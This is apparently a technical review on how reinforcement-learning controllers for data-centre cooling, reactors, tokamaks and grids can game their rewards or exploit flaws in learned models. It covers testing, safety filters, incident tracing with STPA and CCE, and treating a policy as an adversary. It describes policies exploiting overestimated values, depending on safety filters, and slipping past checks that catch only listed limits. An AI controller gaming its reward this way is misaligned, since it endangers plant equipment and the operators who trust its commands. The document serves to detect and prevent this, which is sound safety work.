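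DDPG, an algorithm with a critic but no plant model and no protection against unfamiliar commands, scored about −960 on every dataset that the mediocre policy helped to generate. It scored −178 when all the commands were random. MOOSE, the method developed by Swazinna and colleagues, scored between −83 and −64 on the same six datasets. Overestimation by the critic is a likely reason for DDPG's much lower scores on the mediocre policy's data, since fully random data leave fewer commands untried. But Swazinna and colleagues don't compare the critic's predictions with the actual scores, so these results don't establish that the policy was exploiting overestimates.

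MOOSE trains a policy inside several learned models and penalises it for combinations of state and command that differ from those in the records. It detects these with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar combinations more accurately, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one. MOOSE had the best score on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its performance still depended on varied records. It scored −322 with data from the bad policy alone, −126 when 20% of the commands were random, and −73 when 80% were. On a real plant, someone would have to decide which random commands were safe to try.

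HOFLON applies a similar penalty while the plant is running. Durkin and colleagues designed it for start-ups and changes of product grade, which often depend on the experience of a few operators. They train the critic on the total reward that followed each recorded command, so its training includes no maximum over untried commands. The maximising happens later, when a solver picks the command a with the highest value of

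Q(s, a) − λ₁ × (reconstruction error) − λ₂ × (change from the last command)²

The second term keeps the solver away from unfamiliar commands, and the third limits sudden moves.

In one test, HOFLON had to start up a simulated polymer reactor whose reaction releases heat. The records came from 100 simulated runs under conventional controllers with randomly varied tuning. HOFLON earned an average reward of 13,044, compared with 10,135 for those controllers and 10,583 for IQL, an offline method that avoids evaluating commands outside the records. It also reduced the typical temperature error from about 2 K to 1 K. On a simulated paper machine, it controlled ash and moisture better but paper weight slightly worse, which Durkin and colleagues attribute to the weighting they chose.

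These gains are real within the simulations, because the team tested HOFLON on the same simulated plants that produced the records. Their account of policies pursuing non-existent value describes a general risk, not a failure in these tests. The comparison doesn't include a version of HOFLON without the familiarity penalty, so it doesn't measure how much exploitation the penalty prevented. Durkin and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains. On a real reactor of this kind, choosing a coolant temperature whose value was overestimated could let the reaction run away, though this hazard is inferred.

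*DeepThermal* was deployed in four large coal-fired plants in China. Its reward gives 80% of the weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. A second critic predicts violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature. Before using a simulated step for training, the software adds small random changes to the model's input and discards the step if the output varies too much. For the remaining steps, it subtracts a penalty from the reward when similar situations are rare in the records.

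The second critic, which predicts safety costs, should not underestimate them. A standard way to limit overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. Zhan and colleagues do this for the reward but not for the safety costs, where the lower prediction could make a violation look less likely. An auditor should check this in any similar design, because a policy can exploit an underestimated furnace pressure as readily as an overestimated efficiency. Zhan and colleagues report better combustion efficiency at the plants and no case of exploitation.

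Some studies have looked for exploitation without finding it. *Reinforcement Learning in System Identification* (2022), by Martin H., Fernández and colleagues at the energy company Repsol, is about fitting models to a system's recorded behaviour. It describes a "cheating effect", in which a policy exploits weaknesses in the fitted model, as a common concern. In early experiments, its policies behaved somewhat differently in the learned and original environments but showed no clear trend towards cheating. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging arm, over three random seeds with ten episodes each. It found only small differences, which it attributes to a short prediction horizon and fresh planning at every step. Both results come from simulated robots or simple mechanisms, so they are weak evidence about industrial plants, but they show that exploitation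 does not always occur.

### Penalising disagreement, and the shared blind spot

The main remedy is to train an ensemble of models on the same records, each starting from different random weights or using a different sample of the data. Their predictions should be similar where records are plentiful but tend to spread out where records are sparse, so a wide spread can serve as a warning. Luo and colleagues also used an ensemble in their live cooling controller.

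Swazinna and colleagues describe two algorithms that use model uncertainty as a warning. In MOPO, each model predicts both an outcome and its own uncertainty, and the algorithm subtracts the largest uncertainty from the reward. MOReL ends the simulated episode when the models disagree too much. When rewards are negative, as in the Industrial Benchmark, ending the episode this way needs a penalty, just as a plant trip does, or the policy may seek out uncertain states to end the episode early.

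The earlier example shows how a penalty helps. Suppose five models predict savings of 118, 98, 112, 102 and 110 kW for the tempting setpoint. The average is 108 kW and the standard deviation is about 7 kW, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 101 kW. Their predictions for the familiar setpoint agree to within 1 kW, so it keeps a score of at least 103 kW and the policy correctly stays with it.

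If the five predictions are instead 107, 108, 109, 108 and 108 kW, their standard deviation is only 0.6 kW, and the policy switches to a setpoint that actually saves 100 kW. The penalty measures how much the models differ, so it can be small when they all make the same error. Models trained on the same records all lack whatever the sensors missed. If operators always reduced a furnace's air and fuel together, the records contain no examples of low air with full fuel, and networks of the same design may extrapolate to that condition in much the same way. *DeepThermal*'s input test has a similar weakness, because a model's predictions can vary smoothly and still be consistently wrong.

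A penalty based on distance from the records would catch the unfamiliar mix of air and fuel, but it would miss a danger that depends on something nobody recorded. It also limits improvement, because a policy that stays close to what operators did can't do much better than they did. A stronger penalty on disagreement has a similar drawback.

That drawback led one team to leave the penalty out. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained 25 models on about 18,000 past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The policy had to control how fast the plasma rotates at different distances from its centre. The software picked one of the 25 models at random for each simulated run, so a policy had to work across all of them to score well. The team argued that this made an explicit uncertainty penalty unnecessary.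 Their policy had an average tracking error of 29.5, compared with 84.6 for MOPO.

This comparison can't show whether the penalty is needed, because the team scored the policies on the same learned models. An exploit that worked in most of the 25 models would have improved the score. The approach also depends on the team's stated assumption that the tokamak's true behaviour lies within the range the models span. An error shared by all the models would break that assumption, and the team notes that upgrades over more than a decade had changed how the machine behaves.

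In a live experiment on DIII-D, the policy responded sensibly when the target changed, but the rotation stayed offset from the target. Sonker and colleagues mainly blame the sensor data, because the policy was trained on smooth profiles reconstructed after each experiment but ran on noisier real-time estimates. Nothing in their account suggests that the policy was exploiting the models, and they report no damage.

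## Testing a trained controller before it is connected to equipment

A flaw in a reward, a simulator or a learned plant model can raise the training score, so a high score doesn't rule one out. Seven other tests can help, and the safest order starts with those that need only a computer:

1. Log measures of the real goal separately from the reward.
2. Count how often each command sits at its limit.
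3. Replay the finished policy on a second, independently built simulator.
4. Vary the simulated plant's parameters.
5. Change one command at a time and check that the model's predictions respond as engineers expect.
6. Run the policy in advisory mode, where it recommends commands while people or the existing controller run the plant.
7. Let the policy and the existing controller run the plant on alternate days.

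DeepMind's cooling and fusion projects each used some of these tests, but neither used them all.

### Separate logs and commands at their limits

A reward that combines several goals can rise while one of them gets worse. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in a simulated tokamak the size of ITER, the large fusion reactor under construction in France. Twice a second, the policy adjusts the plasma's current, heating power and elongation. It has to hold the plasma's stored energy and edge safety factor at their targets. The safety factor describes how the magnetic field winds around the plasma, which affects stability. The reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for each target.

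When the team raised the energy target from 200 to 300 megajoules (MJ), the policy restored the energy first. For a while, the total reward rose even though the safety factor was still drifting away from its target. The safety factor recovered later, but someone watching only the total reward would have missed the drift.

Separate logs reveal a reward flaw if someone thought to record the neglected quantity. They don't reveal errors in the simulator that produces them, and they may not reveal a faulty sensor. Halfway through another run, Choi and colleagues subtracted 50 MJ from the energy reading that the policy received. The policy brought the reading back to within 2 MJ of its 270 MJ target, so the true energy settled at about 318 MJ. The team counts this as a good result because it shows that the policy responds to measurements instead of replaying memorised commands. But a log from the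 same sensor would have shown almost no error. On a real plant, at least one measure of the real goal should come from a sensor that the policy doesn't use.

Counting commands at their limits takes just as little effort. If a false saving grows as a command becomes more extreme, training pushes the command until something stops it, as probably happened with the data centre that was cheapest at its coldest setting. A high count is only a reason to look closer. In a test, Choi and colleagues' policy brought both quantities within 5% of target for 85 of 100 pairs of targets. In most of the 15 failures, the current and the heating power had both ended at their maximum, and usually only the safety factor was off target.

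The reward helps explain why the policy gave up accuracy on the safety factor. With illustrative targets of 400 MJ for the energy and 3.0 for the safety factor, a 5% error in the energy multiplies the reward by 0.85, while a 5% error in the safety factor multiplies it by 0.89, so missing the safety factor reduces the reward less. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the actuators had no range left and the policy may have had no way to meet both targets. The safety factor was also too high rather than too low, which is usually more stable.

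A command at its limit can be correct, as the lowest settings were in the simulated office building in July, so a scripted policy is a useful follow-up. Counting commands at their limits also misses exploits that need no extreme command, such as switching a pump on and off too often.

### Commands that only a safety filter makes safe

A safety filter complicates the count because a log of what reached the plant contains only corrected commands. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the usual design, in which the filter uses a model of the plant to predict whether a proposed command would lead to a broken limit and, if so, substitutes the nearest safe command.

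A policy can come to depend on this correction. Suppose a filter raises any water flow through a chiller below 20 kg per second to 20. Proposals of 5 and 20 produce the same flow and earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer 20. It may propose 5 at every step, and nobody will notice while the filter works. If an engineer switches the filter off, or its model is wrong, the pumps may receive the command for 5 and the water could freeze. This hazard is inferred, and it isn't specification gaming as long as the filter protects the real goal.

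Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), the safety guarantee applies to the filtered command and not to the policy alone, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects a command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the square of the correction. With a weight of 0.01, proposing a flow of 5 in the example would reduce the reward by 0.01 × 15² = 2.25 per step, while proposing 20 would incur no penalty. They caution that the result depends on the weight and that the policy may still propose unsafe commands. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made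 the final policy for a simulated running robot safer but lowered its return.

Other researchers leave the penalty out. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward has no safety term, and the policy adapts to the filter only through the filter's effect on what happens next. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this approach by proving that a policy trained behind a filter, with no information about the filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. However, the proof applies to the policy only when it runs with the filter.

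Adding a filter only after training has a different drawback. The policy may repeatedly issue commands that would cross a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections make the commands oscillate. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments with a small drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once they added the filter, while a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly. In a plant, the same oscillation would wear out valves and motors.

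An auditor can check whether a policy depends on its safety filter by logging every command before and after the filter, then running the policy again in the simulator with the filter off. If the policy breaks limits only in the unfiltered runs, the plant's safety depends on the filter, which needs as much scrutiny as the policy. The comparison can't reveal a danger missing from both the filter and the simulator.

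### A second simulator and a range of plants

A false saving in one simulator usually disappears in another, unless both contain the error that caused it. An auditor therefore needs to know how much code and data the two simulators share.

Choi and colleagues tested their finished policy on two altered versions of the simulated plant. Each used a different model of how heat escapes from the plasma, and the team also changed the density, the conditions at the plasma's edge and the share of heating power the plasma absorbs. The typical error rose from 3.2% to 5.3% on one plant and 4.3% on the other, although the sets of targets also differed. This is decent evidence that the policy didn't depend on the details of one heat model. But all three plants ran on the same simulation code, which leaves out the time real actuators take to respond, so a policy that relied on instant actuators could have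 passed on all three.

In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to shut down the plasma safely in SPARC, a tokamak then under construction. They trained it in a fast model, part physics and part neural network, which they had fitted to 336 shutdowns simulated in RAPTOR, a more detailed program. They then ran the policy in RAPTOR, where it brought the current down while staying within the limits the user had set. This test can catch errors that the fast model introduced, but not errors in RAPTOR, because RAPTOR supplied both the data for the fast model and the test.

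Wang and colleagues also suggest a more cautious use of such a policy, which is to have it generate fixed sequences of commands for many conditions. Engineers can then check each sequence on a better simulator before programming it into the machine. Because the sequence is fixed, it won't produce unexpected commands, but it also can't correct for a disturbance.

Varying the simulated plant's parameters reveals a policy that works only when those parameters are exactly right. For a cooling plant, an auditor might vary the amount of dirt on the heat exchangers, the efficiency of the pumps and the offset of each sensor. The ranges should come from measurements, and some values should lie outside those used in training. The test misses anything that isn't a parameter. For example, it can't show how the policy responds to freezing water if the simulator has no formula for ice.

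Any such test covers a finite number of cases. Ziadi and colleagues tried to cover the gaps between them with their certificate for the eight-zone building in Morocco. They calculated how far the next temperatures could differ between a recorded state and any unrecorded state close to it. The bound adds together the effects of differences in temperature, in other conditions such as weather, in commands and in disturbances:

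0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997 °C

The comfort band extends 3 °C either side of its midpoint, which leaves the margin of about 2 °C that Ziadi and colleagues report. The proof also requires every recorded temperature to stay at least 0.997 °C inside the band, or between about 21 and 25 °C. They report only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which does not show that this condition was met.

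The true sensitivities could be larger than the estimates, and any error in the EnergyPlus model would carry over into the certificate. Ziadi and colleagues have not yet tested the policy in a real building. The certificate covers only the policy retrained for comfort, not the one with the reported energy saving. An auditor should check that a certificate and the advertised savings apply to the same policy.

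### Keeping a tokamak controller where its simulator works

If developers know where a simulator is inaccurate, they can train the policy to avoid those conditions. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. Their policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it entirely in simulation and ran it on the machine without further adjustment. In one experiment, the typical error was about 0.5% in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in the position of its boundary.

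The team knew that the simulator represented some plasma states badly. They used rewards to discourage those states and ended the training episode when the plasma met certain conditions, a method they call "learned-region avoidance". Normal steps never earned a negative reward, and ending the episode brought a large negative reward, so the policy had no incentive to end it early.

When a coil's current changes direction, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero if the requested voltage is too low. The simulator represented the supplies only as a delay and an offset. Degrave and colleagues used the same method to deal with this fault. They added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current changed direction.

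The plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile were varied between training episodes, within ranges taken from past experiments. The policy never received these values, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.

Learned-region avoidance works only for problems that someone has listed. It would have missed the mechanical strain in Riedmiller's anecdote, also from a Swiss tokamak, because the objective didn't include strain. Degrave and colleagues don't claim that their training prevents every disruption (a sudden loss of control over the plasma). They advise using an interlock or a simpler fallback controller on any machine that couldn't tolerate a disruption.

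A follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), sped up training by splitting long experiments into shorter episodes that started at different points. The coil currents reset at the start of each episode. The team worried that the policy would learn to raise the currents aggressively, since a reset would come before the currents reached their limit. They kept some of the parallel simulations, typically 25–50%, on the full experiment and didn't see the problem in practice. Developers who train on short episodes can easily check for it by replaying the policy over a full-length run.

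### A cooling model that ignored the commands

The cooling controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane described in 2022 shows how developers can test a policy without a simulator. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulation of either chiller plant, so they couldn't replay the controller on a second simulation or vary the plant's parameters. The controller used neural networks to predict the effects of each command. At each step, it evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of commands that satisfied the command constraints and discarded those that the networks predicted would break a limit on measurements. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

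An early version of the model ignored the commands. The plant's old rules had issued many of the same commands throughout the records, so the model could predict energy use with low error from the other measurements alone. But it predicted the same energy use for every command, which gave the controller no basis for choosing between them.

Luo and colleagues used what they called sensitivity analysis to find the problem. They took a recorded moment, changed only one command, and compared the model's predicted change with the one they expected. For example, running two chillers takes more electricity than running one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons, and a good model has to reproduce both facts. They collected a few dozen such relationships from engineers and past data, then combined the errors into a single score, which became their main criterion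 for deploying a new model.

To fix the model, the researchers cut its inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and used separate parts of the network for different predictions. They accepted that these changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so they trained it only on data from periods when the learned controller had been running the equipment, leaving out about ten times as much data collected under the old rules.

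The model had failed to learn what the commands did. This wasn't specification gaming, because the controller wasn't exploiting a false saving. But the case is still useful for guarding against gaming, because it shows that a model with a low average error can be wrong about what the controller optimises. The same tests could also expose a false saving. If the model predicted that a half-degree change in water temperature would cut the plant's electricity use by a fifth, an engineer would see at once that something was wrong.

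Sensitivity tests miss relationships that nobody thinks to include, and changing one command at a time misses errors that appear only when several commands change together. Testers can also reject a correct prediction because it is unfamiliar. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) quote an operator who was amazed when Google's earlier cooling system learned to save energy in winter by making the water colder than normal.

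### Advisory mode

From 2016, Google's system recommended settings to data-centre operators, who checked them and applied them by hand. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned some better practices this way but found the work too laborious, so in 2018 Google let the system apply settings itself.

Advisory mode lets people who know the equipment see strange commands before any equipment carries them out. However, the policy's commands don't affect the plant, so the test can't show their results. If the policy recommends water at 10 °C while the existing controller keeps it at 7 °C, the next recommendation again starts from a plant at 7 °C. Errors that would build up over several hours therefore don't appear.

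Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's choices with those of the existing rules. Several times they found that the constraints had kept the learned controller from issuing commands that the existing rules had already used on the plant. The constraints were too strict, and the team and Trane relaxed them. In general, though, when a policy repeatedly selects a blocked command, engineers should find out why before relaxing the limit, because the predicted saving may be false.

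The controller also set a chiller to 47 °F, although the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F. The main supply sensor, which defined the limit, still showed 45 °F because the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was accurate instead, the water was too warm and the controller had benefited from a measurement error. They don't establish which sensor was wrong, so this hazard is inferred, and slightly warm water would probably have mattered little. A calibrated thermometer in the pipe would show which sensor was wrong.

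### Alternate days of live control

Both cooling projects arranged a way back to the old controls before handing over the plant. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for broken safety constraints
- automatic failover to a neutral state if one is broken
- smooth transfers during a failover
- two separate checks on every command
- constant communication between the cloud software and the plant
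- removal of commands in which the system has low confidence
- conventional rules as a backup
- human override at any time

The cloud software checks each command against the operators' list of limits, and the data centre's local control system then checks it against its own list. Google also restricted the AI system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which gave up some savings. These safeguards can stop a command that breaks a listed limit, but they are less likely to stop one that wastes energy or wears out a pump while staying within every limit.

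At Luo and colleagues' sites, the learned controller took over only when an operator flipped a switch. It handed back control when it had no command to give, and it was automatically removed from control if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Either side could also turn it off, but only Trane could turn it back on.

The two controllers then ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The team discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The resulting savings of about 9% and 13% are strong evidence, because an error in a model can't reduce a real meter reading. Trane had also tuned the existing rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. Google's earlier figure of around 30% is less reliable, because it compares the system with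 performance before AI control.

Separate logs are still necessary because a reward flaw can remain after a live trial. In one trial, the learned controller kept measurements within their limits about as often as the existing rules did.

Alternating days can also favour one controller. If the policy leaves the building warmer than usual at the end of its day, the existing controller must use more energy to cool it the next morning. Discarding two hours of data removes this effect only if the building recovers in that time, so an auditor should compare the temperatures at each handover. Wear is even harder to attribute to one controller, because both use the same pumps.

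The three months of trials also covered only the period between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high. Choi and colleagues suggest an order for testing fusion controllers that would also suit a cooling plant. Operators would begin where every actuator has room to move and then work gradually towards the limits.

During the trials, Luo and colleagues also retrained the controller's model every day and had it issue exploratory commands 5% of the time, so the three-month average covers many slightly different controllers. A plant that retrains daily needs to repeat the computer tests on each new model before putting it in control.

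## Tracing where a dangerous command would come from

Suppose a cooling plant's log contains a command that could have damaged the equipment. The command may have come from a policy gaming its reward, an intruder, a hardware or software fault, an operator's mistake or a false sensor reading. Finding the source matters because the remedies have little in common. For example, changing passwords may help keep out an intruder, but a policy that games its reward needs a corrected reward and retraining.

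### Five origins compared

The table gives the usual pattern for each origin, though every row has exceptions. The entries come from reasoning about how plants work, not from accident statistics.

| Origin | Authorised channel? | Within the allowed range? | Recurs in the same state? | What would notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Often, with stolen credentials | Either way; an intruder may also change the limits | Only if programmed to | Intrusion detection, sometimes; operators, once the effects show |
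| Hardware or software fault | Sometimes; often a command is missing | Either way | A software bug does; a broken part may act in any state | Equipment alarms and self-tests |
| Operator's mistake | Yes | Usually | Not reliably, unless the written procedure is wrong | Alarms and colleagues |
| False sensor reading | Yes | Usually | When the false reading recurs | A second sensor; intrusion detection only if someone forged the reading |
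| Policy pursuing its reward | Yes | Yes, if the software enforces the range | Yes, if the policy is fixed and has no random element | Operators, if the command looks odd; alarms, only past a limit |

A fault can do great damage without any bad command. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a power interruption that disabled a power station's control system during commissioning. Neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and a steam turbine lost all its lubricating oil as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12 million, and the owner lost another $30 million in income.

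An intruder with stolen credentials can use the same software as the operators. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 worked from the utilities' own distribution management systems. According to Freeman and colleagues, none of the companies that lost power had detected the attackers beforehand. Another company had found intruders in its office network months earlier and tried to remove them. It failed, but its efforts may have hindered them enough to spare it from the attack.

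False readings can come from a worn-out sensor or from an attacker. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) describes an attack on a learned grid controller that reverses the training objective. The attacker searches for false measurements that lead the policy to low-reward commands, and keeps the changes small enough to escape detection. The policy still works as trained, so its commands alone don't reveal the attack.

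A gaming policy would pass most of the checks in the table. It uses its own account, stays within its permitted range and gives intrusion detection nothing to find. Its most useful trait for an investigator is that it repeats itself. Someone can feed the recorded measurements into a saved copy of the policy and see whether the same command comes out. If it doesn't, something else probably sent or altered the command. If it does, the next step is to compare the measurements with an independent sensor. When those were correct too, the policy is the source, and the investigator still has to decide whether it was gaming the reward or had simply learned badly. (Repetition also means repeated demands on the plant's protection.)

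This replay works only with good records. For a controller that retrains daily and explores, like Luo and colleagues', an investigator would need the exact version of the policy and a mark on every exploratory command. Replaying a policy with memory also requires the earlier measurements. The log must also show which commands came from the policy. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with other US agencies and partners in six countries, recommends logging an AI system under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. Without that identity, an investigator couldn't tell the policy's commands from those of an intruder who had taken over its account.

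### Four kinds of unsafe command

In September 1993 an Airbus A320 crashed while landing in Warsaw. Its software "operated exactly as designed", according to the safety engineer John Thomas (2018). The software held back the braking systems until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Its conditions included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway instead of spinning up. The wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrust nine seconds late. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

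Nobody had broken in, and no component had failed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. It treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, and then examines each command in turn. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

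1. The controller doesn't give it, and that leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives it, and that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command lasts too long or stops too soon.

Each entry must also state the context in which a command is unsafe, because engineers would not have included a command that was always unsafe. For example, "the brakes come on" is incomplete without a context that makes it hazardous, such as "during a normal take-off."

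The data centre that was cheapest at its coldest setting makes a good test of the method. The user's question, *2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint*, gives a command, the lowest cooling setpoint, but no context. An analyst has to supply a hazard, and the most serious candidate is water condensing on the electronics. The four kinds of unsafe command then become:

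1. The policy doesn't raise the setpoint when humid outdoor air enters the hall.
2. The policy chooses the lowest setpoint while the hall's surfaces are colder than the dew point, the temperature at which water starts to condense.
3. The policy lowers the setpoint before the cooling plant has dried the air.
4. The policy keeps the lowest setpoint for hours after the weather has turned humid.

All four hazards are inferred. A setpoint that never moves could cause the first, second and fourth, so the list is less varied than it looks.

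The next step in STPA is to turn each entry into a rule for the controller. Keeping the setpoint a few degrees above the measured dew point works better than setting a fixed minimum of 18 °C. Air at 24 °C and 70% humidity has a dew point of about 18 °C, so the fixed minimum leaves no margin. At the same temperature and 30% humidity, the dew point is about 5 °C, and the fixed minimum is far stricter than needed to prevent condensation. The dew-point rule requires a humidity sensor, which someone working only from the energy figures might never have asked for.

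The analyst then works backwards to find why the unsafe command might occur. Leveson and Thomas group the causes under four headings: the controller fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its model of the process is wrong. All five origins fit this scheme. A false reading produces a wrong model of the process. Operators count as controllers, so the analyst treats their mistakes the same way as a machine's. To cover intruders, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the algorithm. Gaming falls under the inadequate algorithm, where one listed cause is that "the specified control algorithm is flawed".

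That label is correct but doesn't help much. With the Airbus, an engineer could read the rule and find the 6.3 tons. A policy's rule consists of thousands of weights, and the flaw behind them is in a reward or a simulator that may no longer be running. If the server-power curve was wrong, every sensor reading in the real hall could be right and the policy would still choose the coldest setting. An STPA of a learned controller therefore has to include the training set-up as well as the plant.

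Two papers have adapted the method to neural networks. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies it to a network with a safety check on its commands, and counts unsafe feedback as well as unsafe commands. In *RL-STPA* (2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues divide the task into phases and test the policy separately in each, because nobody can analyse every combination of state and command in a learned policy. Their example is a simulated delivery drone, and its phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In each phase they add disturbances, such as sensor noise, actuator delays of up to five time steps and wind of up to 40 miles per hour, and look for the conditions that come before a failure. They then use the findings to add new penalties or harder scenarios to training. They acknowledge that the method gives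 no formal guarantee.

For a data hall, the phases might be humid weather, dry weather and the loss of a cooling unit. Disturbance tests alone would probably miss the coldest-setpoint problem, because they are designed to find behaviour that breaks down under noise and delay, and a policy that always chooses the lowest setpoint does so with or without noise. Senczyszyn and colleagues also track safety measures, such as the drone's distance from obstacles, separately from task performance. The equivalent measure for the hall is the gap between surface temperature and dew point, which would reveal the problem. The researchers also add penalties to the reward, which needs some care because each new term can introduce a new flaw, but they repeat the evaluation after each change.

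### Working back from the worst outcome

An STPA of a large plant can identify hundreds of unsafe commands. Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is more selective. A team picks the few events that would harm its organisation most and works back to how an attacker could cause them. Idaho National Laboratory developed CCE to help utilities counter "cyber-enabled sabotage" (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). The method has four phases, each of which can be applied to the data hall.

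Phase 1 ranks the possible events. Freeman and colleagues score each one on six criteria, with 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. They multiply each score by a weight, which in their example is 3 for the area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack, 2 for safety and for confidence in the restored system, and 1 for cost. The maximum is 70 points. The wrecked turbine scored

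3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38

or 54%. They designed the criteria for electric utilities, but a rough version works for a data hall. If the only result of the coldest setpoint is a higher electricity bill, it might score 1 for cost and 0 for everything else, or about 1% of the maximum. Condensation that put the hall out of action for a few days might score 3 for duration and cost and 1 for the rest, which makes 22 points, or 31%. These scores are made up, but the gap between them shows how much depends on whether humid air can reach the cold surfaces.

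Overheating would probably be at the top of a data centre's list of events. The coldest setpoint doesn't cause overheating, and a false saving from cold air pushes a policy away from it. A CCE team would therefore probably spend little time on this case, however odd the behaviour looks. It would instead look for any flaw in the reward or the simulator that could increase a policy's reward for letting the hall get hot.

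In Phase 2, the team collects the information it needs on the systems involved in each chosen event. For condensation, these include the dampers that admit outdoor air, the humidity sensors, the range of setpoints the building management system accepts, and the people who can change that range. With a learned policy, the team should also examine the reward and the simulator, which would lead it to the unconfirmed server-power curve.

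In Phase 3, the team takes the attacker's point of view and writes out how the attacker would gain access, what actions would cause the event and in what order, and what would trigger them. A state of the process itself, such as a nearly full tank, can trigger malicious code. The team also looks for choke points, which many different routes to the same event share. For condensation in the hall, one choke point is the combination of humid air and a surface below the dew point, which must occur whether the cause is an intruder, a stuck damper, a careless operator or a badly trained policy.

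The goal of Phase 4 is to eliminate the event. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a tank that a computer-controlled pump could overfill. A separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power prevents computer commands alone from causing an overflow. They call this a protection, and use "mitigation" for measures that only detect an attack, slow it or speed up recovery. In the data hall, a humidity switch that closes the outdoor-air damper regardless of the control software would also be a protection, provided that outdoor air is the only source of moisture.

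The main advantage of CCE for a learned controller is that this last step doesn't depend on finding the flaw. For example, the humidity switch works even if the server-power curve is wrong.

### The policy in the adversary's place

In CCE, Freeman and colleagues tell the team to assume that the adversary already has access to the plant, including all credentials, understands the critical equipment and has plenty of resources. A learned policy fits parts of this description well. Its developers gave it an account, so it has access from its first day. Its training may cover years of simulated operation, which is far more practice than any human attacker has had.

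Putting the policy in the adversary's place changes Phase 3 the most. An attacker needs engineering drawings, configuration files and perhaps a copy of the equipment to practise on, so CCE teams treat a theft of drawings or a break-in at a supplier as a warning that someone is preparing an attack. A policy leaves no such traces. Defences that make an attack harder, such as dividing the network into separate zones, don't help either, because the policy sends its commands along the route those defences leave open. The team therefore needs to identify the states that score well in the reward or the simulator and lead to the chosen event, rather than what an attacker would need to know. A state trigger needs no special code, because a policy already chooses its commands according to the state of the plant.

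Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) define an attacker without reference to intent. In *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, an agent is an attacker if its reward rises as the system's performance falls, and a defender if the two rise together. They pitted an attacker against a defender on a simulated power grid. The attacker controlled only the tap changers, which adjust the voltage at transformers in steps, while the defender controlled the generators and loads. Late in the run, the attacker had pushed the average voltage more than 5% above normal. The voltage was higher still at two points on the grid, and the researchers thought equipment connected there would probably shut down or be damaged.

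This is a constructed demonstration, because the researchers rewarded the attacker for bad voltages. They also suggest that the attacker may have succeeded partly because of the order in which the two agents acted. The demonstration is still reasonable evidence that ordinary adjustments to one type of device can do harm without any forged or forbidden command.

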